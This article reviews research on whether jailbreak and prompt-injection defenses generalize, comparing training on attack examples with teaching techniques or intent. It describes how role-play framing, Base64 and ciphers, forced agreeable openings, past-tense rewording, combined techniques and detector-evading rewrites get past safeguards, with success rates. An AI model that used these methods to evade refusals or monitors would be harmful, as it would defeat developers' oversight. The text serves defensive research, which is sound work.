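# Do defenses that teach manipulation techniques generalize better than defenses built from attack examples?

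## What is the difference between teaching an attack and teaching a technique?

Developers give large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, safety training that teaches them to refuse some requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. A *prompt injection* is an instruction planted in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, that the model follows as if it came from the user. Defenders work mostly from records of past attacks, such as logs, testers' reports and prompts shared on forums, but they need models that also resist new attacks.

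*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a detector trained on old attacks catches newer ones. Its dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, dated February to December 2023. A detector trained on only the first month missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, even though the attackers were not trying to beat that detector. One response is to collect more attacks, faster. Another is to teach the model the technique that many attacks share, in the hope that it will resist that technique in text it has not seen before.

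### Where the lesson goes in

A developer first trains a model to predict text from a large corpus, much of it from the internet, and then *fine-tunes* it by training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Refusal training happens during fine-tuning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of example used for it. A demonstration pairs a harmful request with a refusal for the model to imitate. A preference comparison pairs a harmless response with a harmful one and marks the harmless one as better. Developers also include helpful answers to ordinary requests, because a model that refused everything would be useless.

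The basic defense against jailbreaks is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly searches for inputs that break the model and trains it to behave correctly on them. Shah and colleagues doubt that this will ever be enough by itself. They point to image classifiers, which are still easy to fool when the attacker can inspect their internals, despite a decade of work and more than 9,000 papers.

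A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a *guard classifier*, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks those it judges harmful. Retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so its refusals often lag months behind the latest jailbreaks, as Piet and colleagues note. Developers can update a classifier with new attacks much more often. In both cases, someone has to decide what the training examples should teach.

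### Three levels of teaching

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, an early analysis of why jailbreaks work, use a mild request as their running example: what tools does one need to cut down a stop sign? A safety-trained model refuses, since the question asks for help with vandalism. Suppose now that somebody hides the question in a piece of fiction, in which a foreman explains the job to an apprentice, and the model answers. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Intent, Not Form*, have a compact notation for such an attack:

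*x* = *w*(*d*(*I*))

*I* is the intent, here to get help cutting down a stop sign. *d*(*I*) is the plain request, the question about tools. *w* is the *wrapper*, the framing that changes the form of the request but not what it asks for, and *x* is the full text that reaches the model. Treating *w* as a function lets it cover translations and ciphers, which change every word of the request and need not add any. Piet and colleagues use a simpler scheme, an exploit joined to a payload, which suits the copy-and-paste jailbreaks of 2023, but a translated or enciphered request can't be divided into those two parts.

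An *instance-level* defense trains on *x* itself. The developer adds the foreman story to the training set, with a refusal as the desired response. The model could then learn to refuse because of any of many features of the text, such as the foreman, the apprentice, the words "stop sign", or the mere presence of dialogue. If it relies on the foreman, a later version that replaces him with a pirate captain will get through.

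A *technique-level* defense aims at *w*, the reusable trick behind many attacks, which in this case is role-play. The developer gathers role-play attacks with many characters and requests, labels them as role-play, or explains that a fictional frame can carry a real request. The model should then resist the pirate captain attack, and also one in which the pirate captain wants to let the air out of a neighbor's tires. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) breaks attacks into smaller reusable "meta-operations", trains a model on combinations of them, and tests it on attacks built from other operations.

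An *intent-level* defense aims at *I* and treats the wrapper as noise. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, work with pairs of prompts, one clean and one wrapped. The model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers then fine-tune it to give the same answer to the wrapped one. If *r* stands for the model's response, the aim is

*r*(*w*(*d*(*I*))) = *r*(*d*(*I*))

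for any *w*. Wu and colleagues make the intermediate step visible: they train the model to write out the plain request it has found in the prompt before it responds. Faced with the foreman story, it would write down the question about tools and refuse that. Foremen and pirates drop out of the lesson, which should therefore hold, in principle, for a wrapper that nobody has thought of yet.

Training of this kind teaches a model to respond to a wrapped request the way it already responds to the plain one. Irpan and colleagues state that it strengthens good behavior the model already has and adds none. A model that answers the plain stop-sign question will therefore learn to answer the wrapped version too.

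The notation also fits jailbreaks better than prompt injections. Without its wrapper, a prompt injection may contain nothing harmful to refuse, because whether it is an attack depends on where the instruction came from. For example, "Forward this message to the accounts department" is an ordinary request from a user but an attack when it comes from a web page.

### Why safety training fails

Which level should generalize best depends on why jailbreaks work. Wei and colleagues propose two explanations, which lead to different expectations.

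Researchers call one weakness in safety training *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets these aims against each other. One such attack asks the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase, after which a refusal would be an implausible continuation. On a set of 32 harmful requests, this attack succeeded against GPT-4 22% of the time. When the researchers replaced the agreeable phrase with a plain greeting, the rate fell to 6%, close to the 3% with no attack.

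The other explanation is *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining data is far broader than safety training data, so a model learns rare languages, file formats and ciphers in which it has seldom or never seen a refusal. GPT-4 answered 34% of the same requests when the researchers used Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, but this had little to do with safety. It lacked the ability to read Base64 that made GPT-4 vulnerable, and 91% of its replies were unclear as a result.

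If competing objectives explain an attack, a training example corrects the balance against only one particular pressure, and the attacker looks for another instruction that exerts as much pressure. A lesson about the technique should reach further, because it can cover any instruction meant to fix the form of the answer in advance. Intent-level teaching has to do more than help the model recognize a harmful request. In the agreeable-phrase attack, the harmful question is in plain sight, so the model can easily find *d*(*I*), but it may still comply. Training has to tie the recognized request to a refusal that survives the pressure. Wei and colleagues doubt that more data would solve the problem, because they trace it to the training objective, which rewards the model for staying close to its pretrained behavior even during safety training.

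When an attack exploits mismatched generalization, examples help against attacks similar to them. Training a model to refuse requests in one cipher covers that cipher and perhaps its close relatives, so the attacker switches to one that the training set left out. Technique-level teaching has a clear advantage, at least in principle, because "an encoded request is still a request" applies to every code the model can read. Intent-level teaching should work better still, because it need not mention codes. Both require the defending model to read the encoded text, which is a real constraint for guard classifiers. A small guard that cannot decode Base64 will not find the intent in a Base64 text, however well its owner has trained it. Wei and colleagues therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

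In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) suggest another cause. Training data may contain too few examples from some areas of harmful content for the model to refuse reliably there, so small changes to a prompt can make it comply. The obvious remedy would be more examples from those areas, which gives some support to training on plain examples. All of these explanations are still hypotheses. Wei and colleagues could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models, and called their own confirmation indirect.

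### The opening case for each side

The first argument for teaching techniques is that a few techniques can produce many attacks. Ten techniques, applied one at a time to a hundred harmful requests, give 1,000 attacks, without counting variations in wording. If attackers can combine up to three different techniques, there are 175 combinations and 17,500 attacks, even when the order of stacking is ignored.

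Attack techniques can also be combined effectively. On Claude v1.3, Anthropic's model from spring 2023, the agreeable-phrase attack succeeded with none of Wei and colleagues' 32 requests. An instruction that ruled out the usual wording of refusals succeeded with 16%, and Base64 with 38%. A prompt that combined all three succeeded with 66%. Wei and colleagues suspect that combinations may be the hardest attacks to defend against, and a defender who collects them one by one will certainly fall behind. Teaching the individual techniques looks more efficient, but it assumes that a model that resists each technique will also resist them in combination. The Claude results are a reason to be careful about that assumption, because the model always resisted the agreeable phrase on its own, yet the combination still succeeded more often than Base64 alone.

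The best argument for plain examples is that attackers reuse texts. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard an account with instructions to a language model and try to talk their way into other players' accounts. Each player could read the full text of every attack on their account. The game's 563,349 attack records, which include players' tests of their own defenses, contain only 271,378 distinct texts. When an attack broke a player's defense, the player used it against somebody else within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar texts that were in circulation but had never reached that player. In 23.2% of successful hijacks, the attacker used a text they had earlier received. A defense that only memorized known texts would have been useful in that game. It is harder to tell how much it would have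 missed, since players may have copied texts from elsewhere.

The jailbreaks of 2023 changed slowly as well. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector every week on its own verdicts, with no new human labels, it missed 0.3% of attacks instead of 4%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. They add that this self-training fails against a completely new attack.

Chen and colleagues also give a reason, unrelated to how models learn, to prefer techniques. Anyone who reads a working attack in a security log can use it, so the researchers suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that security tools might describe the technique and leave out the attack's full text.

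One problem with teaching techniques is that most of them have honest uses. Novelists write role-play, and programmers paste encoded text. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 specifically to refuse harmful role-play. They report that role-play attacks failed on it, including one that worked on GPT-4 for 75% of the requests. But the model also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play frames, and for each of the 32 harmful requests at least one other attack succeeded. If they were right about the training, it stopped role-play attacks but also made the model refuse harmless role-play, and it did not protect against other techniques. This evidence comes from one old model, and the claim about its training is an inference from outside the company. Wu and colleagues warn that if a wrapper surrounds only harmful requests in the training data,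 the model can learn to treat the wrapper itself as a cue for refusal, so they put the same wrappers around harmless requests too.

A future attack may also use a technique missing from the list. In 2023 GPT-4 could not reliably follow instructions in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and Wei and colleagues expected that a successor might. A list written for one generation of models needs new entries whenever the next generation gains new abilities.

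### Why the levels shade into one another

Developers can't fine-tune a model on a technique or an intent directly, only on texts that exemplify it. A model trained on a hundred role-play attacks may learn to recognize role-play as a technique, or it may learn only those hundred texts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that models fine-tuned on a fixed set of wrapped prompts and clean answers tend to memorize the surface forms of the training data. A defense designed at the intent level can therefore have nearly the same effect as an instance-level one. The level of a defense describes the signal the developer puts into training, and only a test on attacks kept out of that training can show what the model learned.

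The boundaries are also gradual on the input side. A jailbreak template with a blank for the request is more than one attack, because it works with any number of requests, but it is much narrower than "role-play". Role-play is narrower than "fiction", which is narrower than "any framing that leaves the request unchanged". A developer who teaches that last category is teaching intent. One way to order these lessons is by how many different *w* each should hold for, from a single text to every possible wrapper.

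In 2024, it was still an open problem how far along that range ordinary training gets a model. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) list more than 200 research questions, including how to ensure that fine-tuning on a small number of adversarial samples generalizes correctly. They saw little evidence that training against bad behavior in simple, well-known contexts carries over to more complicated ones. For instance, ChatGPT did not appear to hold stereotypes in simple tests, but showed them strongly once a prompt gave it a persona to play.

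## How can we tell whether a defense generalizes to new attacks?

Researchers test a defense on attacks that they kept out of its training. These may be near-copies of training attacks, or new wordings of a familiar trick. They may also come from a dataset that somebody else collected, or from an *attack family* (a group of attacks made by the same method or technique) that was absent from the training data. In the hardest test, an attacker develops attacks against the defense itself. A defense can stop every near-copy and still fail the other tests, so a claim that it stops "unseen" attacks means little until we know how those attacks differ from the training data.

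### Random splits and new wordings

The easiest test is a random split, in which a researcher shuffles a collection of prompts, trains on most of it and tests on the rest. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, ran this test and a harder one on the same 5,441 synthetic prompts, about half of them malicious. Akhi fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, to tell the malicious prompts from the harmless ones. Most of the prompts consist of a task such as summarizing, a short document in quotation marks, and one inserted instruction, which is either an attempt to hijack the model or an innocent request. To remove some easy cues, Akhi put both kinds of instruction sometimes inside the document and sometimes after it, and included words such as "ignore" and "override" in harmless prompts too.

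On a random split, the classifier scored 100% in every run, but 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. These shared openings don't by themselves reveal whether a prompt is malicious, because malicious and harmless prompts use the same tasks and documents, but they show how closely the test data resembled the training data. A random split is a reasonable check that training worked, but it can't show much about whether the defense generalizes to new attacks.

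Some studies describe the result of such a split as generalization. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, tested a system that wrote its own blocking rules while it processed 260 prompts, then froze the rules and ran it on 260 "unseen" ones. The same share of attacks, 0.38%, got through in both halves. But both halves came from AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the second half tested no new technique. The learned rules stopped only 68.5% of the new prompts, and a separate check on the model's outputs caught all but one of the rest.

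A slightly harder test uses the same technique in different words. Akhi's second split did this for the attack types covered in training, using documents and attack sentences that appeared only in the test set. The classifier again caught all 323 attacks of those types, so it had not just memorized sentences. It might have learned to recognize attempts to hijack the model, or only some feature that all attacks of one type share.

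### Withholding a whole family

A *held-out family* is an attack family that appears only in the test. Akhi withheld three: encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces for the model to reassemble, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5%, only 9.5 percentage points above the 66.0% that a rule calling every prompt malicious would have scored on the same test set. In a repeat of the experiment, the classifier caught 88.1% of the split instructions but only 18.2% of the encoded ones, perhaps because split instructions still consist of readable words. The test included only eight malicious prompts in other languages, too few to judge performance on that family.

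The classifier scored 76.2% with a quarter of the original training data and about the same with all of it, so more data of that kind did not help. Akhi then added 24 examples of encoded and split instructions. On a test of those two families and the harmless prompts, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. The gain carried over to encodings and phrasings that were not in the 24 examples, so the classifier seemed to have learned the two techniques from those few examples.

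A further test with harmless prompts suggests otherwise. Akhi encoded some harmless instructions, and the original classifier judged 92.0% of them correctly. After training on the 24 examples, all attacks, it judged 9.3% correctly. It had learned to treat encoding as a sign of an attack, the mistake that Wu and colleagues warn about. If the test had contained only attacks, this mistake would have looked like successful generalization.

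The result also depends on how researchers divide attacks into families. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how they get past a model's safeguards, in a hierarchy of families, categories and "leaves". Withholding one leaf is an easier test than withholding its whole family, since similar attacks stay in the training data. MLCommons also keeps its choice of attacks secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

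Results from one family of attacks are weak evidence of whether a defense generalizes. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares defenses by *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful result. Attacks from a genetic search, which repeatedly mutates prompts and keeps the best, succeeded against a guard classifier 3% of the time. Attacks directed by a language model succeeded about 19% of the time, although the language model tried a median of only 24 candidates for each harmful behavior and the genetic search tried 720. Against a defense that adds a prompt encouraging the model to refuse, the genetic search succeeded 75% of the time and the language model 7%. A researcher who tested only one of these attack families would therefore rank the two defenses incorrectly for the other.

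### Testing on somebody else's data

Even when the technique stays the same, another team's dataset will differ in format, topics and style. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much these differences affect detectors that read a language model's internal activations. Fomin trained detectors on 17 of 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The metric was AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt, and random guessing scores 0.5.

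A detector built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.996 with ordinary random splits but 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. One likely reason is that many of the datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a detector can classify a prompt by recognizing its source. A classifier that Fomin trained to identify the source was right 96.6% of the time. But Fomin does not claim that such shortcuts cause the whole drop. Removing the 14 most suspicious features barely changed the result, and none of seven standard remedies closed the gap.

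Fomin also withheld entire categories of attack. For jailbreaks, this was only slightly harder than withholding one dataset. Detectors classified 70.8% of the prompts correctly when one jailbreak dataset was missing from training and 69.8% when both were. Some of the mixed datasets also contain jailbreaks, which weakens the comparison, but it still suggests that a new dataset of a known kind of attack can be nearly as hard to detect as a new kind of attack. For plain harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% with one dataset withheld to 44.6% with the whole category withheld.

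Akhi's classifier had the same difficulty on a public set of human-written prompt injections, catching 22.2% of them. In this kind of test, the technique, topic, format and language all change at once, so we can't tell from the score alone which of them caused a detector to fail. Splitting by date, as Piet and colleagues did, has a similar drawback, because each new month brings some new techniques and some old ones in new words. Part of their dataset also samples prompts for each day according to users' votes, so a prompt that stayed popular could appear in both the training month and later months.

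The choice of outside data can change which detector performs best. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) tested several kinds of detector on three outside collections. Fine-tuned language models were strongest overall, but a simple model based on word frequencies remained competitive on the collection whose harmless prompts imitate the wording of attacks.

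### Confident mistakes

AUC measures only how well a detector ranks prompts. To use a detector, an operator also has to choose a threshold, the score above which it blocks a prompt, before the new attacks arrive. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three publicly released prompt-injection detectors under this constraint. Biswas set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, and kept it fixed as the attacks changed. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1%, for one detector on jailbreaks, to 97%, for another on instructions that were hidden in documents and contained nothing harmful in themselves.

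The detectors gave the attacks they missed an average attack probability of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, which rates them as almost certainly safe. Sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer would therefore not have helped much. These probabilities are better evidence than Biswas's "severity" score, which stays near its maximum throughout. Biswas concedes that the score is high partly because of how it is calculated. The thresholds were as low as 0.004, and any attack that falls below such a threshold counts as a confident miss.

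Calibration error, a common check on such probabilities, measures how far they differ from how often the detector is right. It can look low overall even when it is high on attacks. For one detector it was 0.062 over 60 attacks and 778 harmless prompts together, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Biswas also tried a general language model as the detector. It usually scored hidden instructions higher than harmless documents (AUC 0.909), yet missed 80.5% of them at the threshold chosen earlier. A new threshold might fix that problem, but it wouldn't help a detector that gives attacks and harmless documents the same scores.

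### Attacks made for the defense

All the tests so far use attacks that were not designed to beat the defense being tested. An *adaptive attack* is designed to beat a particular defense. If it succeeds, the defense has a weakness, but if it fails, we learn only that this attacker, with this much time and skill, did not find one. An attack that has been changed to get past a defense must also still work on its target. When Biswas had a language model reword prompt injections to get past one detector, the share the detector missed rose from 59% to 99%, but only 15% of the reworded injections both got past the detector and still controlled the target model.

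Adaptive attacks are the best test of security, but they give little evidence of why a defense worked. A defense may withstand them because it learned to recognize a manipulation technique or because it blocks anything unusual. Testing on attack families held out of training shows more directly what the defense learned, provided those families are really new to it.

### When a withheld family is not new

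*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that seems to generalize to new attacks. It protects the system prompt, the hidden instructions that an application's developer gives a model, which attackers often extract by asking many slightly different questions. The researchers withheld each of four attack families in turn, and the detector caught 99.98% of the withheld attacks on average, with no false alarms.

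The four families generate their queries in different ways, including paraphrase, random mutation and a trained attacking agent, but the classifier in this test receives only a graph of which queries resemble one another and how strongly, not their text. All four families send long runs of similar queries, so in the graph a withheld family looks much like the three in training. The detector did find a pattern that these attackers share, as a technique-level defense should. But we can't tell from this result how it would handle an attack without that pattern, such as one spread over many accounts, which the researchers exclude. The detector was also less accurate in a test on jailbreaks, where it caught 93.65% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 10.11% of the harmless prompts.

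Attacks can also overlap in what they ask for. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond AUROC* that the attacks of one family in a public collection all made the same underlying request and differed mainly in the strings added to it. A detector could catch the whole family by recognizing that request, so the researchers rebuilt the family with 850 different requests.

Overlap can also come from pretraining, where it is harder to check. *Escalate or Close* (2026), a study of detectors for attacks on websites, notes that withholding an attack family from fine-tuning doesn't ensure that it is new to a pretrained model, because providers don't fully document their pretraining data. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language model security, lists this kind of data leakage among nine common pitfalls.

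Biswas found that we cannot measure an attack's novelty by how different its text looks. A classifier could tell each new set of attacks from the original set almost perfectly, including the jailbreaks that the detectors handled well.

A better check is to train the same defense without any attack techniques. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that adjusts a few of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. After training on plain harmful requests alone, the model rejected 96.44% of attacks on average. Adding human-written jailbreaks and machine-generated attack strings to the training data raised this to 96.58%, so those techniques can hardly explain the defense's success. Showing that technique-level training causes resistance to a new family of attacks requires this kind of comparison.

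### Why the success rate needs a second number

A defense can reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything. Akhi's test shows how misleading the number can be on its own. The classifier missed 278 of 811 attacks, or 34.3%, and flagged 24 of 418 harmless prompts, or 5.7%. A public detector from the company deepset missed no attacks but flagged 332 of the harmless prompts, or 79.4%. Suppose that 10,000 prompts arrive, that 100 of them are attacks, and that both detectors keep these error rates:

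| Detector | Attacks missed, of 100 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 9,900 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Akhi's classifier | 34 | 568 |
| deepset's detector | 0 | 7,863 |
| A rule that flags everything | 0 | 9,900 |

If every missed attack succeeds, the ASR is 34% for Akhi's classifier and zero for both deepset's detector and a rule that blocks all traffic. Akhi's classifier therefore scores worst, even though it is the only one of the three that an application could plausibly use. Even Akhi's classifier would raise about nine false alarms for every attack it caught. For a model that refuses harmful requests itself, the equivalent of a false alarm is *over-refusal*, refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

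The false-alarm rate also has to be measured on realistic traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set a detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts. On messages from real chatbot users, it flagged between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. They recommend reporting the detection rate for each attack family separately, at a fixed, low false-alarm rate on the kind of traffic the detector will handle.

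### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Suppose that a model trained on techniques resists a held-out family better than a model trained on plain attack examples. The lesson about techniques deserves the credit only if the two training runs matched in these respects:

1. Amount of data. Both models need the same number of examples and about the same amount of text, because an attack with an explanation is longer than the attack alone.
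2. Variety. Both training sets should cover the same techniques, requests and wordings. For Akhi's classifier, 24 examples of missing attack types did more than four times as much data of the old types. A technique-level training set that happens to include more kinds of attack could win for that reason alone.
3. Base model. Fomin's detector caught 98.9% of one set of prompt injections when it was built on Llama-3.1-8B, and none of them when it was built on the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B.
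4. Answer format. Technique-level training may teach a model to write an analysis before it answers. If the other model refuses in a single sentence, the chance to reason at length could explain the difference. A fair control would write an analysis of similar length that does not name the technique.
5. Harmless controls. Both training sets need the same harmless requests in the same wrappers, and the researchers should compare the two models at equal rates of over-refusal or false alarms. Otherwise a model that rejects nearly everything encoded, as Akhi's classifier came to do, can look like the one that learned more.

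## How well does training on attack examples protect against other attacks?

Adversarial training means repeatedly attacking a model and training it on the attacks that worked. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this with language models of very different sizes. In each round, they built 200 new attacks against the current version of the model and added them to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some ordinary and some from the pool, so that training covered both old and new attacks.

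Most of these models were classifiers for simple tasks such as recognizing spam, and each attack added a short string of text that changed the classification. On several tasks, five rounds cut the ASR from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% at every model size. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. These conditions are close to ideal for training on examples, because the defender knew exactly how the attacker worked and could produce as many attacks as needed.

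Howe and colleagues then tested models trained against GCG, a method that uses a model's internals to search for an effective string, on a weaker search method called BEAST. The models resisted BEAST too, at every model size. Training on weak attacks gave little protection against strong ones. Training on random strings cut GCG's success against small models only from above 95% to below 75%, and it helped larger models even less.

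The string's position also mattered. In training, it always came at the end of the prompt. When the researchers inserted it 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the very start, no model resisted reliably, even though the same method had produced the string. They ran this test only once because it was expensive.

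The loop also favors the attacker in computing power. At every model size in the study, when the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker needed more computing power to keep succeeding 2% of the time, but less than twice as much. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew.

### Near and distant attacks

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried only to stop a model from giving real help with building a bomb, which should have been an easier problem. They fine-tuned three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary requests mixed with a fixed set of 3,725 known attacks covering many harmful topics. Attacks made up 11%, 15% and 16% of the training data in the three versions. They did not attack the new models and then retrain them.

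The researchers tested these versions with PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request based on the target's answers. PAIR produced 338 answers that a classifier flagged as harmful against the original GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only one against the three fine-tuned versions combined, and that one was a false positive. The drop was smaller than it sounds, because most PAIR attempts had already failed against the original model. Human graders counted an answer as a success only if it gave usable details beyond those on Wikipedia, and by that standard PAIR succeeded in about 0.38% of attempts against the original.

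Two other attacks still worked. One was a hand-written question about an unusual type of device, phrased like an essay topic. The other searched for a string of characters that would make the model comply.

| Attack | Original model | 11% attacks in training | 15% | 16% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Known jailbreaks | 4.36% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 0.38% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hand-written question | 100% | 10% | 50% | 60% |
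| Searched strings | 100% | 97% | 51% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the success against PAIR to its similarity to the training data, which already contained the kind of jailbreak PAIR writes. This also explains the failures, since an essay question looks like an ordinary request and a searched string doesn't look like anything a person would write. But similarity can't explain why the version with the most attack data resisted the strings completely, yet did worse on the hand-written question than the version with the least. Chance may have played a part, because the researchers graded only ten answers per model for that question. They also suspect that more work on the strings would have broken the third version.

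Withholding one type of attack from training at a time tests the effect of closeness more directly. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* with a detector built on BERT, an older and much smaller language model. When the data was split at random, the detector missed 1.7% of jailbreaks. Three of the withheld types were variations on telling the target model that it has special powers or permissions, so when one was withheld, the other two stayed in the training data. The detector missed none of the attacks in two of these types and 4% in the third. It missed 8% of the ethical appeals, which argue that breaking the rules is the moral choice and which the researchers considered the most distinct type.

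The pattern fits, but the evidence is limited. The detector missed 4% of role-play attacks, the same as for one of the three closely related types. Another classifier, which was just over 80% accurate, assigned most of the type labels, so some attacks of a "withheld" type probably remained in the training data. Even the worst result is fairly good, perhaps because these were all human-written English jailbreaks with a shared vocabulary. Many mention OpenAI, for example, or the rules they tell the model to break.

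### Rewording the request

Simple rewordings can get past a model's safety training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) turned 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. GPT-4o complied with 1% of the direct requests, 57% when given one past-tense version of each, and 88% when given up to 20. Future-tense versions reached 61%. Another model, R2D2, had been adversarially trained against GCG, which prepared it for strange strings but not for ordinary questions like these. Its compliance rose from 23% on the direct requests to 98% in the past tense.

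A few hundred examples fixed the problem. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. They varied how many ordinary conversations they mixed in:

| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | ASR in the past tense | Over-refusal |
|---|---:|---:|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
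| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The over-refusal test used harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. Harmless questions in the past tense, such as a history student's, would have been a harder test, because the 394 refused examples were all in the past tense.

The model's new resistance extended to requests absent from its fine-tuning. In the notation *x* = *w*(*d*(*I*)), these requests kept the wrapper *w* but changed the intent *I*. Wang and colleagues in effect tested the reverse, changing the wrapper while keeping roughly the same intent, and the protection was unreliable. A defender who collects examples of one wrapper can therefore expect some protection against other requests in that wrapper, but much less against the same request in a different one.

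Plain paraphrases are an intermediate case. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024), Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues took 100 harmful requests that GPT-4o refused when asked once and generated about 1,000 paraphrases of each. At least one paraphrase got a harmful answer for 67% of the requests. This rose to 89% when they replaced the paraphrases with about 1,000 related questions on the same subject.

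These numbers depend heavily on the number of tries. On average, 22 of the 1,000 paraphrases worked, so GPT-4o handled about 98% of them safely. When the researchers counted a request as broken only if ten paraphrases worked, the 67% fell to 38% and the 89% to 68%. Mistakes by the language model that judged the answers could also inflate the numbers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, at random, 63% of requests would appear broken after 1,000 tries even if every answer were harmless. The results show that refusal training covers most simple paraphrases of the requests a model refuses, but that a patient attacker can still find some that work.

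Addepalli and colleagues also measured closeness, using a separate model that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. Attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo succeeded less often the closer they were to the original request. That supports the closeness explanation, but GPT-3.5 Turbo also answered 29% of the original requests, so its safety training may never have covered some of them.

"Close" is harder to define for a language model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion cite earlier research in which refusal training in English carried over to other languages, even though the words differ. Changing a request's tense alters only a few words, but it got past the refusals. They suggest, without testing it, that models represent the same request similarly across languages but represent past and present tense differently.

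### From one example to a thousand

If protection extends only a short way from the training examples, a defender can add new examples around each new attack. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this with six attack strategies against GPT-4o and two smaller models, each behind a guard classifier. Their best method had four steps:

1. Observe one successful attack for each strategy.
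2. Show that attack to a language model, together with a different harmful request. The model first summarizes the strategy and then writes a new attack that uses it. The researchers made 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
3. Fine-tune the guard on the observed attacks, the generated variants and an equal number of harmless prompts.
4. Adjust the guard's threshold so that the whole system refuses about as often as before.

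The paper's abstract reports that this cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on known strategies and more than 15 on new variants. The main text gives consistent reductions of 99.6% and 93.6%, or factors of about 250 and 16.

Each new variant modified a strategy that was already among the guard's examples. The variant of PAIR added translated words, misspellings and stray characters. Another variant hid the request in a paragraph instead of in code or a table, and a third switched from one cipher to another. In the most ambitious variant, the attacker still led a conversation gradually toward a forbidden topic but also encoded each message, which combined two strategies that had appeared separately in the examples. The harmful requests in the test were all new, so it is a good test of whether the guard can stop modified versions of known attacks when they carry new requests,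 but it did not hold out any family of attacks.

Peng and colleagues also tested whether the variants were necessary by replacing them with repeated copies of the observed attacks, keeping the training set the same size. The guard then let through 12% of attacks across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained on 1,000 variants per strategy, so the improvement came from the variety of the attacks rather than the amount of training data.

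The experiment doesn't show whether the variants taught the guard the technique. The language model that wrote them had to identify the strategy first, so the process did use knowledge of the technique. But the guard never saw the summaries. It received only finished attacks and a label, which is an instance-level signal. Still, a thousand attacks that share a strategy but differ in their requests and wording are close to what a technique-level defender would collect on purpose. One way to find out would be to generate equally varied attacks without asking for a summary and see whether the guard still does as well.

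Another of the paper's defenses used the same generated attacks to write text-matching rules. These rules worked well on known strategies but lost much more of their effect on the new variants. Good variants therefore aren't enough on their own, because a defense can learn either something broader or little more than their wording, depending on how it uses them.

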